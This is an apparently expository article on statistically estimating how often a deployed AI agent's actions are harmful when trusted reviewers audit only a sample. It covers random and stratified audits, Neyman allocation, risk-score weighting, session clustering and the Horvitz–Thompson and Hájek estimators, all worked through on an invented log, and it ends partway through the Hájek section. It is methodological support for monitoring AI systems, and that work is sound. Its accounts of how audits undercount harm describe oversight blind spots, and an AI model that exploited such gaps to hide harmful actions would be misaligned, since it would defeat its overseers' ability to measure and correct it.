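# Estimating error rates when only some actions are reviewed: sampling-based ratio estimators and model-based imputation

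## The rate to be estimated and what an audit leaves unknown

Trusted reviewers can check only a small share of an AI system's many actions, so how often the system does harm has to be estimated. Survey statisticians have long worked on the same problem, because a statistical office can interview only some of the households whose income it wants to report. Epidemiologists face it when everyone gets a cheap screening test but only a few people can have the reliable one. Social media companies face it when they estimate how much of what their users see breaks the rules.

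Sampling-based methods select actions for review at random, with known probabilities, then weight the reviewed actions so that they represent the unreviewed ones too. The resulting estimate is usually a ratio of estimated total harm to the total number of actions. Imputation methods instead use a model to predict the missing verdicts. An analyst can also combine the two.

The harm rate is the share of a defined set of actions that a full careful review would label harmful. An action is audited if a trusted reviewer has labeled it, and unreviewed otherwise. An action's audit probability is the known chance that the selection procedure picks it for review. An automated judge is a model that scores every action cheaply but makes errors. A flag means the judge classified the action as harmful.

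### Which actions, over what period

The choice of unit alone can change a rate several times over. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Both rates in each pair can be correct because a user who sends hundreds of messages in a week needs only one worrying message to be counted. For suicidal thinking, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the definitions also differed because the message figure included implicit signs as well as explicit ones.

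For agents, meaning AI systems that can run code, call other software or send messages, the error rate is usually measured per action or per session. Sometimes the available data allow only one of these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic could not reliably link those calls into sessions, so deployments that make many calls in a row count for more in the figure than deployments that finish in a few. The 0.8% is therefore a share of tool calls, and the share of deployments that ever do something irreversible could be quite different.

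Content platforms mostly count exposures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence at Pinterest as the fraction of a day's user views that went to violating content. Meta counts views because one violating post may reach a million people or nobody. This assumes, as Meta states, that harm grows in proportion to views. The number of views can also exceed the number of people who saw an item. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, someone who looks at the same item once a day for a week adds seven views but only one viewer.

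The definition should also state what the rate excludes. Meta's measure covers surfaces that together account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, and it omits private conversations. The violative view rate in Google's *Transparency Report* is the share of YouTube video views in a three-month period that went to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam. Google warns that expanding the rules to cover new kinds of content will raise the rate, even if nothing on the site has changed.

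*SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines its error rate precisely. A run counts as harmful if the booking that the agent confirms matches a hazard condition, such as a 40 °C session with a particular guest on the list, and a program checks this against the server's log. The same log shows whether the site ever served the agent the page with the relevant fact about that guest. The paper excludes runs that end in infrastructure failure or unreadable output from the denominator and reports them separately. This exclusion can change the rate. If 10 of 100 runs are harmful, the rate is 10%, but if 20 of the harmless runs crashed and are excluded, it rises to 12.5%.

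A usable target is therefore something like "the share of all tool calls made by this deployment in September that a full careful review under the current policy would label harmful". This describes a log that already exists, but people deciding whether to keep a system running usually want the rate in future use. Skinner and Wakefield (2017), in *Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Complex Survey Data*, distinguish the mean of a finite population, which a complete review would reveal exactly, from the mean of the hypothetical process that generated it, which no review of one log can determine. Brus, writing about soil surveys in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, can think of no observational study whose real interest is the process. He allows that data collected over time may be an exception, and a deployed agent's log looks much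 more like that exception.

### An invented log of 100,000 actions

Suppose an agent has taken 100,000 actions, an automated judge has scored all of them, and reviewers have time to check 1,000. Because this example is invented, we can compare estimates with the true error rate, which would never be known in practice.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
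| Unflagged | 196 | 97,804 | 98,000 |
| Total | 996 | 99,004 | 100,000 |

The true harm rate per action is 996 in 100,000, or 0.996%. The table does not give enough information to calculate the rate per session. If the log held 5,000 sessions of 20 actions each, the harmful actions could be in as few as 50 sessions (1%) or as many as 996 (19.9%).

The judge flags 80.3% of the harmful actions (its sensitivity) and leaves 98.8% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity), which is decent by most standards. Yet the raw flag rate is 2%, twice the true rate, and 60% of the flags are false alarms. This happens because harm is rare. Wrongly flagging 1.2% of 99,004 harmless actions produces more flags than correctly flagging 80.3% of 996 harmful ones. OpenAI gives the similar example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people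 than sick ones.

Counting only the flags that a reviewer confirms removes false alarms but still leaves out every harmful action that the judge missed. It gives a rate of 800 in 100,000, or 0.8%. Facebook (2021) noted the same limitation for hate speech. Of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user reported it, but this figure didn't measure how much they had failed to catch. Reviewing all 2,000 flags would also take twice the budget, although reviewing a random half would give nearly the same answer.

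The other simple option is to ignore the judge and review 1,000 actions drawn at random from the whole log, each with an audit probability of 1%. Such an audit finds about 10 harmful actions on average. Skinner and Wakefield give the variance of the resulting estimate as

(1 − n/N) × S²/n

where n is the number of audited actions, N the number in the log, and S² the variance of the outcomes across the log, which for a yes-or-no outcome is very nearly the rate times one minus the rate. With n = 1,000, N = 100,000 and S² = 0.00986, the square root comes to 0.0031. This is the standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and its average over repeated audits: about 0.31 percentage points, on a rate of one point. Roughly 19 audits in 20 would turn up between 4 and 16 harmful actions, so an honest team with an unremarkable sample could report anything from 0.4% to 1.6%.

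### Bias, variance, mean squared error and coverage

These three procedures fail in different ways, and four standard measures describe how. R is the true rate, r is the estimate, and E is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over repetitions:

bias = E(r) − R

Variance is the scatter of the estimates around their own average, whether or not that average is right:

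variance = E[(r − E(r))²]

Mean squared error combines the two, since an estimate can miss because the procedure leans to one side or because the particular sample was unlucky:

mean squared error = E[(r − R)²] = bias² + variance

Coverage concerns the interval reported with the estimate. If L and U are its lower and upper ends, then

coverage = probability that L ≤ R ≤ U

When Meta reports with 95% confidence that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of a certain kind, it means that about 95 of 100 ranges calculated this way, each from a fresh sample, would contain the true figure.

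The measures for the invented log are as follows, in percentage points except in the last column. The root mean squared error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is on the same scale as the rate.

| Procedure | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | +1.004 | 0 | 1.004 | no interval |
| Confirmed flags, from 1,000 randomly chosen flags | −0.196 | 0.022 | 0.197 | about 0% |
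| Simple random audit of 1,000 actions | 0 | 0.312 | 0.312 | about 93% |

In the middle row, counting confirmed flags comes closer to the true rate, on average, than the random audit does, even though only the audit is unbiased. But the interval from the flag count is a narrow band around 0.8% that almost never contains the true rate of 0.996%.

The estimate from flagged actions has a low error only because of the numbers chosen for this example. Suppose that 1% of the unflagged actions were harmful instead of 0.2%. The true rate would then be 1.78%, but the reviewers of flagged actions would still report 0.8%, because they see none of the 98,000 actions that the judge did not flag. The random audit is noisy, but an analyst can estimate the size of the noise from the audit itself.

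The usual interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) has 93% coverage here, a little short of the promised 95%. It fails mainly when the sample contains five harmful actions or fewer. The estimate and its standard error are then both too small, and the whole interval lies below the true rate, so the errors tend to make the system look safer than it is. Little (2022), in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, warns that this interval performs very poorly in small samples when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. Meta gives only an upper limit for its rarest violations, for example that no more than 4 views in 10,000 showed terrorist propaganda.

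If the target is the future rate, the factor (1 − n/N) drops out of the variance, as Skinner and Wakefield show for simple random sampling with independent outcomes. For an audit of 1,000 of the 100,000 actions, this raises the standard error only from 0.312 to 0.314 percentage points. Reviewing all 100,000 would leave no error in the rate for the log, but the estimated rate of the process that produced it would still have a standard error of 0.03 points. These figures assume that the process stays the same. A new model version or a new group of users can shift the rate by far more, and a larger audit of the old log would not detect that shift.

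### Three sources of justification

"Averaging over repetitions" leaves open what is supposed to repeat, and statisticians have given different answers.

Design-based inference treats the outcomes as fixed. Each of the 100,000 actions either was harmful or was not, and the only randomness is in which actions the selection procedure picks. Bias and variance are then averages over all the samples that the procedure could have drawn from this one log. The approach needs no theory of why the agent does harm, but every action must have an audit probability above zero because, as Skinner and Wakefield point out, no weighting can make up for actions that could never enter the sample. Brus considers validity the strength of the approach, meaning that the stated uncertainty is about right if the sample is large enough. An audit that yields only 10 harmful actions may be too small for this to hold.

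Model-based inference treats the sample as fixed and the outcomes as random draws from an assumed process. An analyst might assume that the chance of harm depends only on the judge's score and the tool in use, fit that relation on the audited actions, and predict the others. The sample need not be random, and a good model gives more precise answers for the same number of reviews. But "unbiased" here means that the errors average to zero over all the logs the model could have generated, so the predictions for any one log can still be too high or too low on average. Brus simulated a field with values around 10, sampled it mostly where the values were high, and filled in the rest with a standard interpolation method that is unbiased in this sense. The predictions for that field averaged 0.48 too high. An auditor who reviews mainly suspicious-looking actions and models the rest runs the same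 risk.

Model-assisted inference relies on random sampling for its validity and uses a model's predictions to make the estimate more precise when those predictions are good. If they are poor, the interval widens but should still contain the true value about as often as stated. Brus tested this with 5,000 random samples of 25 units from one simulated population, once with a suitable model and once with a clearly wrong one. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in 93.1% of samples under the suitable model and 94.8% under the wrong one, while the average standard error rose from 0.387 to 0.772 with the wrong model. The outcome in that test was continuous. If the outcome were a rare yes-or-no harm, most samples of 25 would contain no harm at all, so this result carries over only to much larger audits.

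Proponents of design-based and model-based estimation have disagreed for decades, but they share a goal. Little describes it as an interval that is as narrow as the data allow and contains the true value at close to its stated rate.

### Why a label is missing

Whatever the approach, 99,000 of the 100,000 labels are missing, and what we can infer about them depends on why they are missing. Let A be 1 if an action has a trusted label and 0 if not, let y be the action's true outcome, and let x be all the information recorded for every action, such as the judge's verdict.

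Labels are missing completely at random if the probability that A = 1 is the same for every action. A simple random audit meets this condition, so the audited actions differ from the full log only by chance.

Statisticians call the labels "missing at random", somewhat misleadingly, if the probability that an action is audited depends on x but, given x, not on y. Suppose the team audits 500 flagged and 500 unflagged actions, chosen at random within each group. About 201 of the 1,000 will be harmful, but 20.1% is far too high an estimate for the whole log. The audited actions are representative within each group, so weighting the two group rates by the groups' known shares of the log gives the true rate, 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.996%. Little credits Donald Rubin's papers of 1976 and 1978 with working out when an analyst can leave the selection process out of the model, as this calculation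 does.

Labels are missing not at random if the probability of review depends on the outcome itself even after allowing for x. This happens when reviews start from user complaints. Suppose that 0.2% of unflagged actions are harmful, and that a harmful one has a 3% chance of review and a harmless one 1%. About 0.6% of the reviewed ones will then be harmful, three times the true rate, and nothing in the reviewed data will reveal the error. Hand-picked cases can cause a similar bias. Because its pilot used 17 selected episodes and one small model, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a paper on the harm agents do while recovering from errors, cautions that "its counts are not prevalence estimates".

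Random sampling prevents bias in which actions are selected, but not bias from missing verdicts. Some sampled actions may have no verdict because the log is incomplete or the reviewer cannot tell what happened, and those actions are unlikely to be typical. If 50 of the 1,000 audited actions have no verdict and 9 of the other 950 are harmful, the harm rate in the sample is between 0.9% and 5.9%, depending on how many of the 50 were harmful. Narrowing that range requires a model of why the verdicts are missing, so Little counts missing verdicts among the limits of design-based inference.

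## Choosing which actions to review

A team that wants to generalize from reviewed actions to unreviewed ones has to make its main decisions before anyone reviews anything. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every action in the population, including any that the judge failed to score.
2. Sort the actions into groups, which statisticians call strata, or give each action a risk score.
3. Set an audit probability above zero for every action.
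4. Draw the sample with a random number generator.
5. Store the audit probabilities with the log.

An action missing from the list has an audit probability of zero. New posts on Pinterest may not have a risk score yet, so Dobi and colleagues give them the day's median score to keep them in the population. The analyst later weights each reviewed action by one divided by its stored audit probability, so an action with a 1% chance of review stands for 100 actions. If reviewers swap in cases that look more interesting, the weights are wrong, and reviewing more actions doesn't correct them.

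Pinterest also stores how each sampled item's views are split across countries and parts of the site, so analysts can estimate a separate rate for each country from the same daily sample.

### Why flagged or reported actions are not enough

Reviewers find the most harm among actions that the judge flagged or users reported. If the team reviews only those actions, the 98,000 unflagged actions in the invented log have an audit probability of zero. The result, like the count of confirmed flags, is then only a lower limit on the overall rate unless the team makes further assumptions.

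User reports are also an unreliable measure of how common violations are. Dobi and colleagues note that users under-report many harms, that some people don't report content they went looking for, and that rare violations yield too few reports to track. Across Pinterest's policies, the estimated share of views that went to violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

A team that has already reviewed some flagged actions may still be able to use those reviews. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) describes an algorithm that chooses which cases to add to or drop from a selective audit. It makes the chance of being in the audit as unrelated as possible to the error-prone measurement (here, the flag) among cases with the same background characteristics. If 2% of the actions in the log are flagged and 100 flagged actions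 already have labels, the team would need to review 4,900 unflagged actions to match that share. If the audit can include only 1,000 actions, the team would keep 20 of the flagged ones and add 980 unflagged ones.

The method assumes that labels are missing at random, given the flag and the background characteristics. This is doubtful if the earlier cases came from complaints. But if a colleague drew them at random from the flagged actions, they can all be used as the audit of the flagged stratum.

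### Dividing the log into strata

A simple random sample is the easiest design to defend, but the number of reviews it needs grows quickly as failures become rarer. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.036% for a controller of the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, random testing would need roughly 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100.

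Stratified sampling draws a separate random sample from each stratum. Even if every stratum gets its proportional share of the reviews, this removes the random variation in how many flagged actions enter the sample. Reviewing exactly 20 flagged and 980 unflagged actions reduces the standard error from 0.31 to 0.26 points.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this gain on real data. The researchers hid the labels on model outputs that people had already labeled in full, then revealed labels only for the outputs that each sampling method selected. On tasks where people had compared two responses, the mean squared error without score strata was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large as with ten strata per group. For one system in a test of whether answers were supported by their cited evidence, it was almost three times as large. The gain disappeared when the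 researchers shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

Adding strata can make the estimate less accurate. With a budget of 100 labels, dividing each of four task groups into ten score bins made 40 strata, and 30 of them got only two labels each. Five bins per group gave a lower error.

### The best split between flagged and unflagged actions

Reviews need not be proportional to stratum size. Let W_h be stratum h's share of the log, N_h its number of actions, n_h its number of reviews, and S_h the standard deviation of outcomes within it, about √(p(1 − p)) for a stratum with harm rate p. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the variance of the weighted estimate, which in this notation is

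variance = Σ W_h² × S_h² × (1/n_h − 1/N_h)

Only the part with 1/n_h depends on how the team divides its reviews. The problem is therefore to minimize Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h while keeping the total number of reviews at n. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the fixed total and setting the derivative for each stratum to zero gives

W_h² S_h²/n_h² = λ for every stratum

The left side is approximately how much one more review in stratum h would reduce the variance. At the best split, an extra review is worth the same everywhere. Solving for n_h gives

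n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

where the sum runs over all strata. Reviews should be proportional to stratum size times standard deviation. This is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same derivation to show that proportional allocation is the answer to a different problem: it minimizes a bound on the error that holds however much the outcomes vary within each stratum. That makes it a reasonable choice for a team that knows nothing about the variation.

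In the invented log, 40% of flagged actions and 0.2% of unflagged ones are harmful. Each stratum's share of the log times its standard deviation is 0.02 × 0.490 = 0.0098 for flagged actions and 0.98 × 0.0447 = 0.0438 for unflagged ones, so the unflagged stratum should get about 82% of the reviews.

| Design for 1,000 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | Harmful actions found, on average | Standard error (points) |
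|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20 | about 980 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Proportional strata | 20 | 980 | 10 | 0.26 |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 201 | 0.20 |
| Optimal split | 183 | 817 | 75 | 0.17 |

The equal split finds almost three times as many harmful actions as the optimal split, but its estimate is less precise because 96% of its variance comes from the unflagged stratum, which contains the harm the judge missed. Reviewers check 500 of the 98,000 unflagged actions, so each reviewed action represents 196, and finding one more harmful action among them raises the estimated rate by 0.2 percentage points. Finding one more among the 500 flagged actions they review raises it by only 0.004 points. Adding an unflagged review would reduce the variance 20 times as much as adding a flagged one.

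Under the optimal split, a flagged action is still much more likely to be reviewed than an unflagged one (9.2% versus 0.83%). Most reviews go to unflagged actions only because there are 49 times as many of them.

The optimal split is as precise as a simple random sample of about 3,400 actions. Any number of flagged reviews between 100 and 300 keeps the standard error below 0.18 percentage points, so the split doesn't need to be exact. However, in about 19% of such audits, reviewers would find no harm in any of the 817 unflagged actions they check. The estimate would then be close to 0.8%, and the usual variance formula would wrongly assign zero variance to the unflagged stratum.

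When some reviews take longer than others, Morikawa and colleagues allocate reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the time per review. If flagged actions take four times as long to check as unflagged ones, the ratio of flagged to unflagged reviews should be half what it would be if both took the same time.

### Planning before the harm rates are known

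The optimal split depends on the standard deviations, which depend on the harm rates that the audit is supposed to estimate. One option is to plan for the worst case, as Norris (2018) does for US health insurance claims in *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits*. She avoids a pilot audit because it would make a clinic pull its records twice. Instead, she uses the claim amounts, which auditors know in advance, to find the error rate that would produce the largest variance, and plans for that rate.

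For harm, where each action counts equally, the required number of reviews is largest when the rate is 50%. At that rate, a simple random audit of the invented log would need about 27,750 reviews for a margin of error of half a percentage point. At the true rate of about 1%, it would need roughly 1,500. When harm is rare, even a rough guess from an earlier audit is a much better basis for planning than assuming a rate of 50%.

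Guessing too low a rate of harm among unflagged actions also increases the variance. The equal split would be optimal if 1 in 10,000 unflagged actions were harmful. A team that assumed this rate would review 500 actions from each group, and if the true rate were 1 in 500, its estimate would have 41% more variance than necessary.

The judge's own confidence can also guide how labels are divided among strata, but Liu and colleagues found that this could either reduce or increase the error. They estimated the variation within each stratum from the automatic scores and allocated labels accordingly. Across the 19 systems in the citation test, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, compared with proportional allocation. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, so the estimated variation there was almost zero and its labels were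 cut from 25 to 5, but people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while moderating them reduced it in 20.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. Their outcomes are probably much more common than harm in the invented log, where proportional allocation has 2.4 times the variance of the optimal split. A reasonable compromise for rare harm is to favor flagged actions, but less strongly than an allocation based on the judge's confidence would.

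A pilot audit can estimate the variation directly, but a small pilot may lead to a worse allocation than a guess would. A pilot of 100 unflagged actions would find no harm about 82% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and a team that trusted it would send all remaining reviews to the flagged stratum. Morikawa and colleagues simulated this kind of failure with 100,000 items in five strata, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Allocating labels by the pilot's estimates gave a mean squared error 3.8 to 37.9 times that of the optimal split. Giving every stratum the same number of labels gave a mean squared error only 1.4 to 1.5 times the optimum.

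The pilot-based method did worse relative to the optimum when the total budget was larger. In a test estimating a text classifier's error rate on real online comments, its mean squared error was 1.3 times the optimum with 100 labels and 15.7 times with 2,000. Morikawa and colleagues propose choosing each label in turn. Their method draws a plausible variance for every stratum from the range consistent with the labels so far, then samples from the stratum where the drawn variances imply the largest improvement. A stratum with few labels has a wide range, so it is still reviewed occasionally. In the five-stratum simulation, this method stayed within about 15% of the optimum. It requires labels to arrive one by one, which may not suit a team that reviews in batches.

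Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use two waves instead. The first is a random pilot that estimates σ, the standard deviation of the outcome among episodes with the same recorded features. In the second wave, the audit probability is

min(1, max(floor, λσ))

where λ is now a constant that makes the expected number of reviews match the budget. The floor guarantees every episode a minimum chance of review.

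In their simulations, uniform auditing had only 7.7% more variance than the optimum. The two-wave design had 7.6% more than the optimum with 20,000 episodes, 3.8% with 100,000 and 1.8% with 500,000, so the pilot brought almost no benefit at the smallest size. Uniform auditing probably left little room for improvement because the outcome was whether an agent succeeded at its task, which varies by a similar amount in most groups. Any success rate from 20% to 80% gives a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.5. In the invented log, the standard deviations of the flagged and unflagged strata differ by a factor of 11, so unequal audit probabilities reduce variance much more.

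When harm is rare, simply pooling the pilot's labels with later ones in the final estimate tends to give a rate that is too low. If the pilot happens to find too little harm in a stratum, the stratum looks uniform and gets few further reviews, so its estimate stays too low. If the pilot happens to find too much, the stratum gets many further reviews, which bring the estimate back down. In Liu and colleagues' citation test, nominal 95% intervals from pooled labels covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Ameur and colleagues instead fix in advance which episodes belong to each wave and use that wave's own audit probabilities.

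### Weighting by a risk score

Dividing actions into two strata uses only the judge's verdict. If the judge also produces a score, each action can have its own audit probability. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) gives the ideal probability as proportional to the square root of each item's contribution to the variance. For rare harm, this means an action four times as likely to be harmful should be about twice as likely to be reviewed. The same pattern appears in the invented log, where flagged actions are 200 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, but their optimal audit probability is only 11 times as high.

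Pinterest's daily system gives each item j the weight

w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε)

where C_j is its number of views, s_j its risk score, and ε a small positive floor. The exponent ν controls how much views matter, and γ how much the score matters. Setting both to 0 gives every item the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so of two posts with equal views, one scored 0.9 is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as one scored 0.1. The score affects only which items the system samples, and never serves as the label.

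To draw the sample, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(U)/w_j, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights w_j tend to have smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept. This takes one pass through the data, and the system holds at most m items in memory. The system also stores the largest kept result, τ, so that an analyst can approximate each item's audit probability as 1 − exp(−w_j τ).

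Over a year of daily runs, adding the risk score to weighting by views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. These factors don't measure the width of the confidence intervals. Finding more violations doesn't always make the estimate more precise, as the equal split in the invented log shows.

Dobi and colleagues tested precision in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% violated a policy. A few items had very many views, and the risk scores were informative but imperfect. They drew 10,000 items in each of 500 trials per setting:

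| Score exponent γ | Violating items in the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | baseline |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 46% narrower than at 0 |
| 2 | not given | about 15% narrower than at 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times as wide as at 1 |

With an exponent of 4 on the score, an item scored 0.9 is over 6,000 times as likely to be sampled as one scored 0.1 with the same number of views. Most samples contain almost no low-scoring violations, but any that appear get a very large weight. A handful of these items dominated the estimates, even though the samples contained many violations.

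The best exponent depends on how the scores relate to the probability of a violation. In this simulation, that probability rises much faster than the score, from about 0.5% at a score of 0.5 to about 99% at a score of 0.9. If the scores were accurate probabilities of harm, the square-root rule would suggest an exponent near 0.5. A team should test Pinterest's setting on its own judge before adopting it.

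Dobi and colleagues monitor uneven weights through the effective sample size, the size of an equally weighted sample that would be as precise. If a_i is the weight of sampled item i in the final estimate, Leslie Kish's approximation is

effective sample size = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

In the simulation, the effective sample size fell to 43% of the actual sample at an exponent of 1, 8% at an exponent of 2, and about 1% at an exponent of 4. The formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for the benefit of sampling more where harm is likely, so it works better as a warning about extreme weights than as a measure of precision. At an exponent of 1, it implies wider intervals than sampling by views alone, although the actual intervals were much narrower. For the optimal split of the invented log, it gives only 849, although that split is as precise as a simple random sample of 3,400.

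The effective sample size does not always show a loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less informative, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. The effective sample size barely changed, while the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations found. For a new policy, it advises piloting exponents of 0 and 1 for a few days, then choosing the smallest exponent that finds enough violations while keeping the effective sample size above a preset minimum.

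*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines strata with score-based weights inside each stratum. The strata limit the effect of badly calibrated scores, while the weights still direct labels toward likely errors.

The floor should be chosen as carefully as the exponent. Any floor above zero gives every action some chance of review, but a tiny one does little to improve precision. If a harmful action in the invented log had an audit probability of 1 in 100,000, drawing it would add 100 percentage points to the estimated rate. A safer method is to set aside 100 of the 1,000 reviews for a simple random draw from the whole log. Every action then has at least a 0.1% chance of review, and no single action can add more than one percentage point. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of reviews for groups that matter in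 their own right, because minimizing the error of the overall rate can leave a small group with almost no reviews.

### Reviewing whole sessions

Reviewers often can't judge an action without reading what came before it, so it may be practical to sample whole sessions. But actions in the same session tend to be similar. If an agent misunderstands its instructions and takes ten harmful actions as a result, reviewing all ten adds little information about how common harm is across the log beyond what reviewing one would provide.

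The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows compared with a simple random sample of the same number of actions:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of actions reviewed per session. The correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between sessions; *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) defines it the same way for texts by the same writer. The effective sample size is the number of reviews divided by the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 responses per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the actual number of responses.

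Measured correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 language-model answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as 407 independent answers. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that, for some measures that accumulate over a conversation, the effective sample size can drop from thousands of turns to dozens of conversations.

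Suppose the invented log consists of 5,000 sessions of 20 actions each, and reviewers read 50 complete sessions chosen at random. They still label 1,000 actions, but with a correlation of 0.1 between actions in the same session, the design effect is 2.9 and the standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.53 points. If all the harm were confined to about 50 of the 5,000 sessions, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and about 60% of audits would find no harm.

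Reviewing whole sessions can still be efficient if reviewers need a lot of time to read the context. With a design effect of 2.9, it is more efficient if each action takes less than about a third of the time needed to review an action drawn individually. Reviewing two random actions from each of 500 sessions would bring the design effect down to 1.1, but reviewers would have to read the context of ten times as many sessions. A team can also give sessions that contain a flag a higher audit probability, as long as every other session keeps some chance of selection. If reviewers label every action in a selected session, the audit probability to store for each action is that of its session.

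## Estimating the rate from the sampling design

Suppose the team reviews 200 of the 2,000 flagged actions in the invented log and 800 of the 98,000 unflagged ones, which is close to the optimal split. A flagged action then has an audit probability of 10% and stands for 10 actions. An unflagged one has an audit probability of about 0.82% and stands for 122.5. Reviewers find 80 harmful actions among the flagged ones and 2 among the unflagged ones. The estimated number of harmful actions in the log is

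80 × 10 + 2 × 122.5 = 1,045

or 1.045% of the log, against a true rate of 0.996%.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

This calculation is an example of the estimator that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Let y_i be 1 if action i is harmful and 0 if not, π_i its audit probability, and A_i 1 if the team audited it and 0 if not. The estimated harm rate is

r = (1/N) × Σ A_i y_i / π_i

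where the sum runs over all N actions, although only audited ones contribute. The proof that it is unbiased takes three lines:

E(Σ A_i y_i / π_i) = Σ E(A_i) × y_i / π_i, because the outcomes and audit probabilities are fixed

= Σ π_i × y_i / π_i, because A_i equals 1 with probability π_i

= Σ y_i, the true number of harmful actions

The proof requires only that every audit probability is correct and above zero. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, and the team doesn't have to select actions independently. The estimator is still standard in recent work on using models to choose which items people label, such as *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026).

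The variance depends on more than the individual audit probabilities. If the team selects each action independently, it is

variance = (1/N²) × Σ y_i² × (1 − π_i) / π_i

In this formula, a harmful unflagged action contributes 121.5 to the sum and a harmful flagged one contributes 9. For other designs, the formula also needs the probability that both actions in each pair are sampled together. Strief and Meeden note in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that these joint probabilities can be impossible to compute in practice, so analysts often use an approximation. Stratified sampling avoids the problem because its variance has a simple exact formula.

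### Basu's elephants

An unbiased estimator can still be useless. Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, imagined a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Three years ago, an elephant called Sambo was of average weight for the herd, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The statistician objects that this isn't random sampling. They compromise on a plan that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

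The plan selects Sambo. The owner wants to estimate the total weight by multiplying Sambo's weight by 50, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If the plan had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

If every elephant weighed 4 tonnes, the true total would be 200 tonnes. The estimate would be 4.04 tonnes in 99 cases out of 100 and 19,600 tonnes in the other. Over repeated samples, the estimates average exactly 200 tonnes, but *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) observes that every possible sample gives an estimate far from the truth.

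The estimator works well when outcomes are roughly proportional to audit probabilities, because every y_i / π_i is then about the same. The elephant example violates this condition, since Sambo is almost 5,000 times as likely to be selected as any other elephant but weighs about the same. Little takes the example as evidence that people who weight their data can't ignore models. The weights imply a model, and if that model is unreasonable, estimates are less precise and confidence intervals have worse coverage.

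Jaroslav Hájek replied to Basu in 1971 that the estimator becomes more useful as part of a ratio. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, give his alternative, which uses a second quantity a_i whose total is already known:

estimated total = (Σ a_i over all units) × (Σ A_i y_i / π_i) / (Σ A_i a_i / π_i)

For the elephants, a_i could be the weight three years ago. With only one elephant in the sample, the selection probability cancels, so the estimate is the herd's old total multiplied by the ratio of the sampled elephant's current weight to its old weight. If that elephant is Sambo, the estimate equals the owner's, which is 50 times Sambo's current weight. If it is Jumbo, and Jumbo has grown by 5%, the estimate is the old total plus 5%.

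### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Setting a_i to 1 for every action gives what statisticians now call the Hájek estimator of a rate:

r = (Σ A_i y_i / π_i) / (Σ A_i / π_i)

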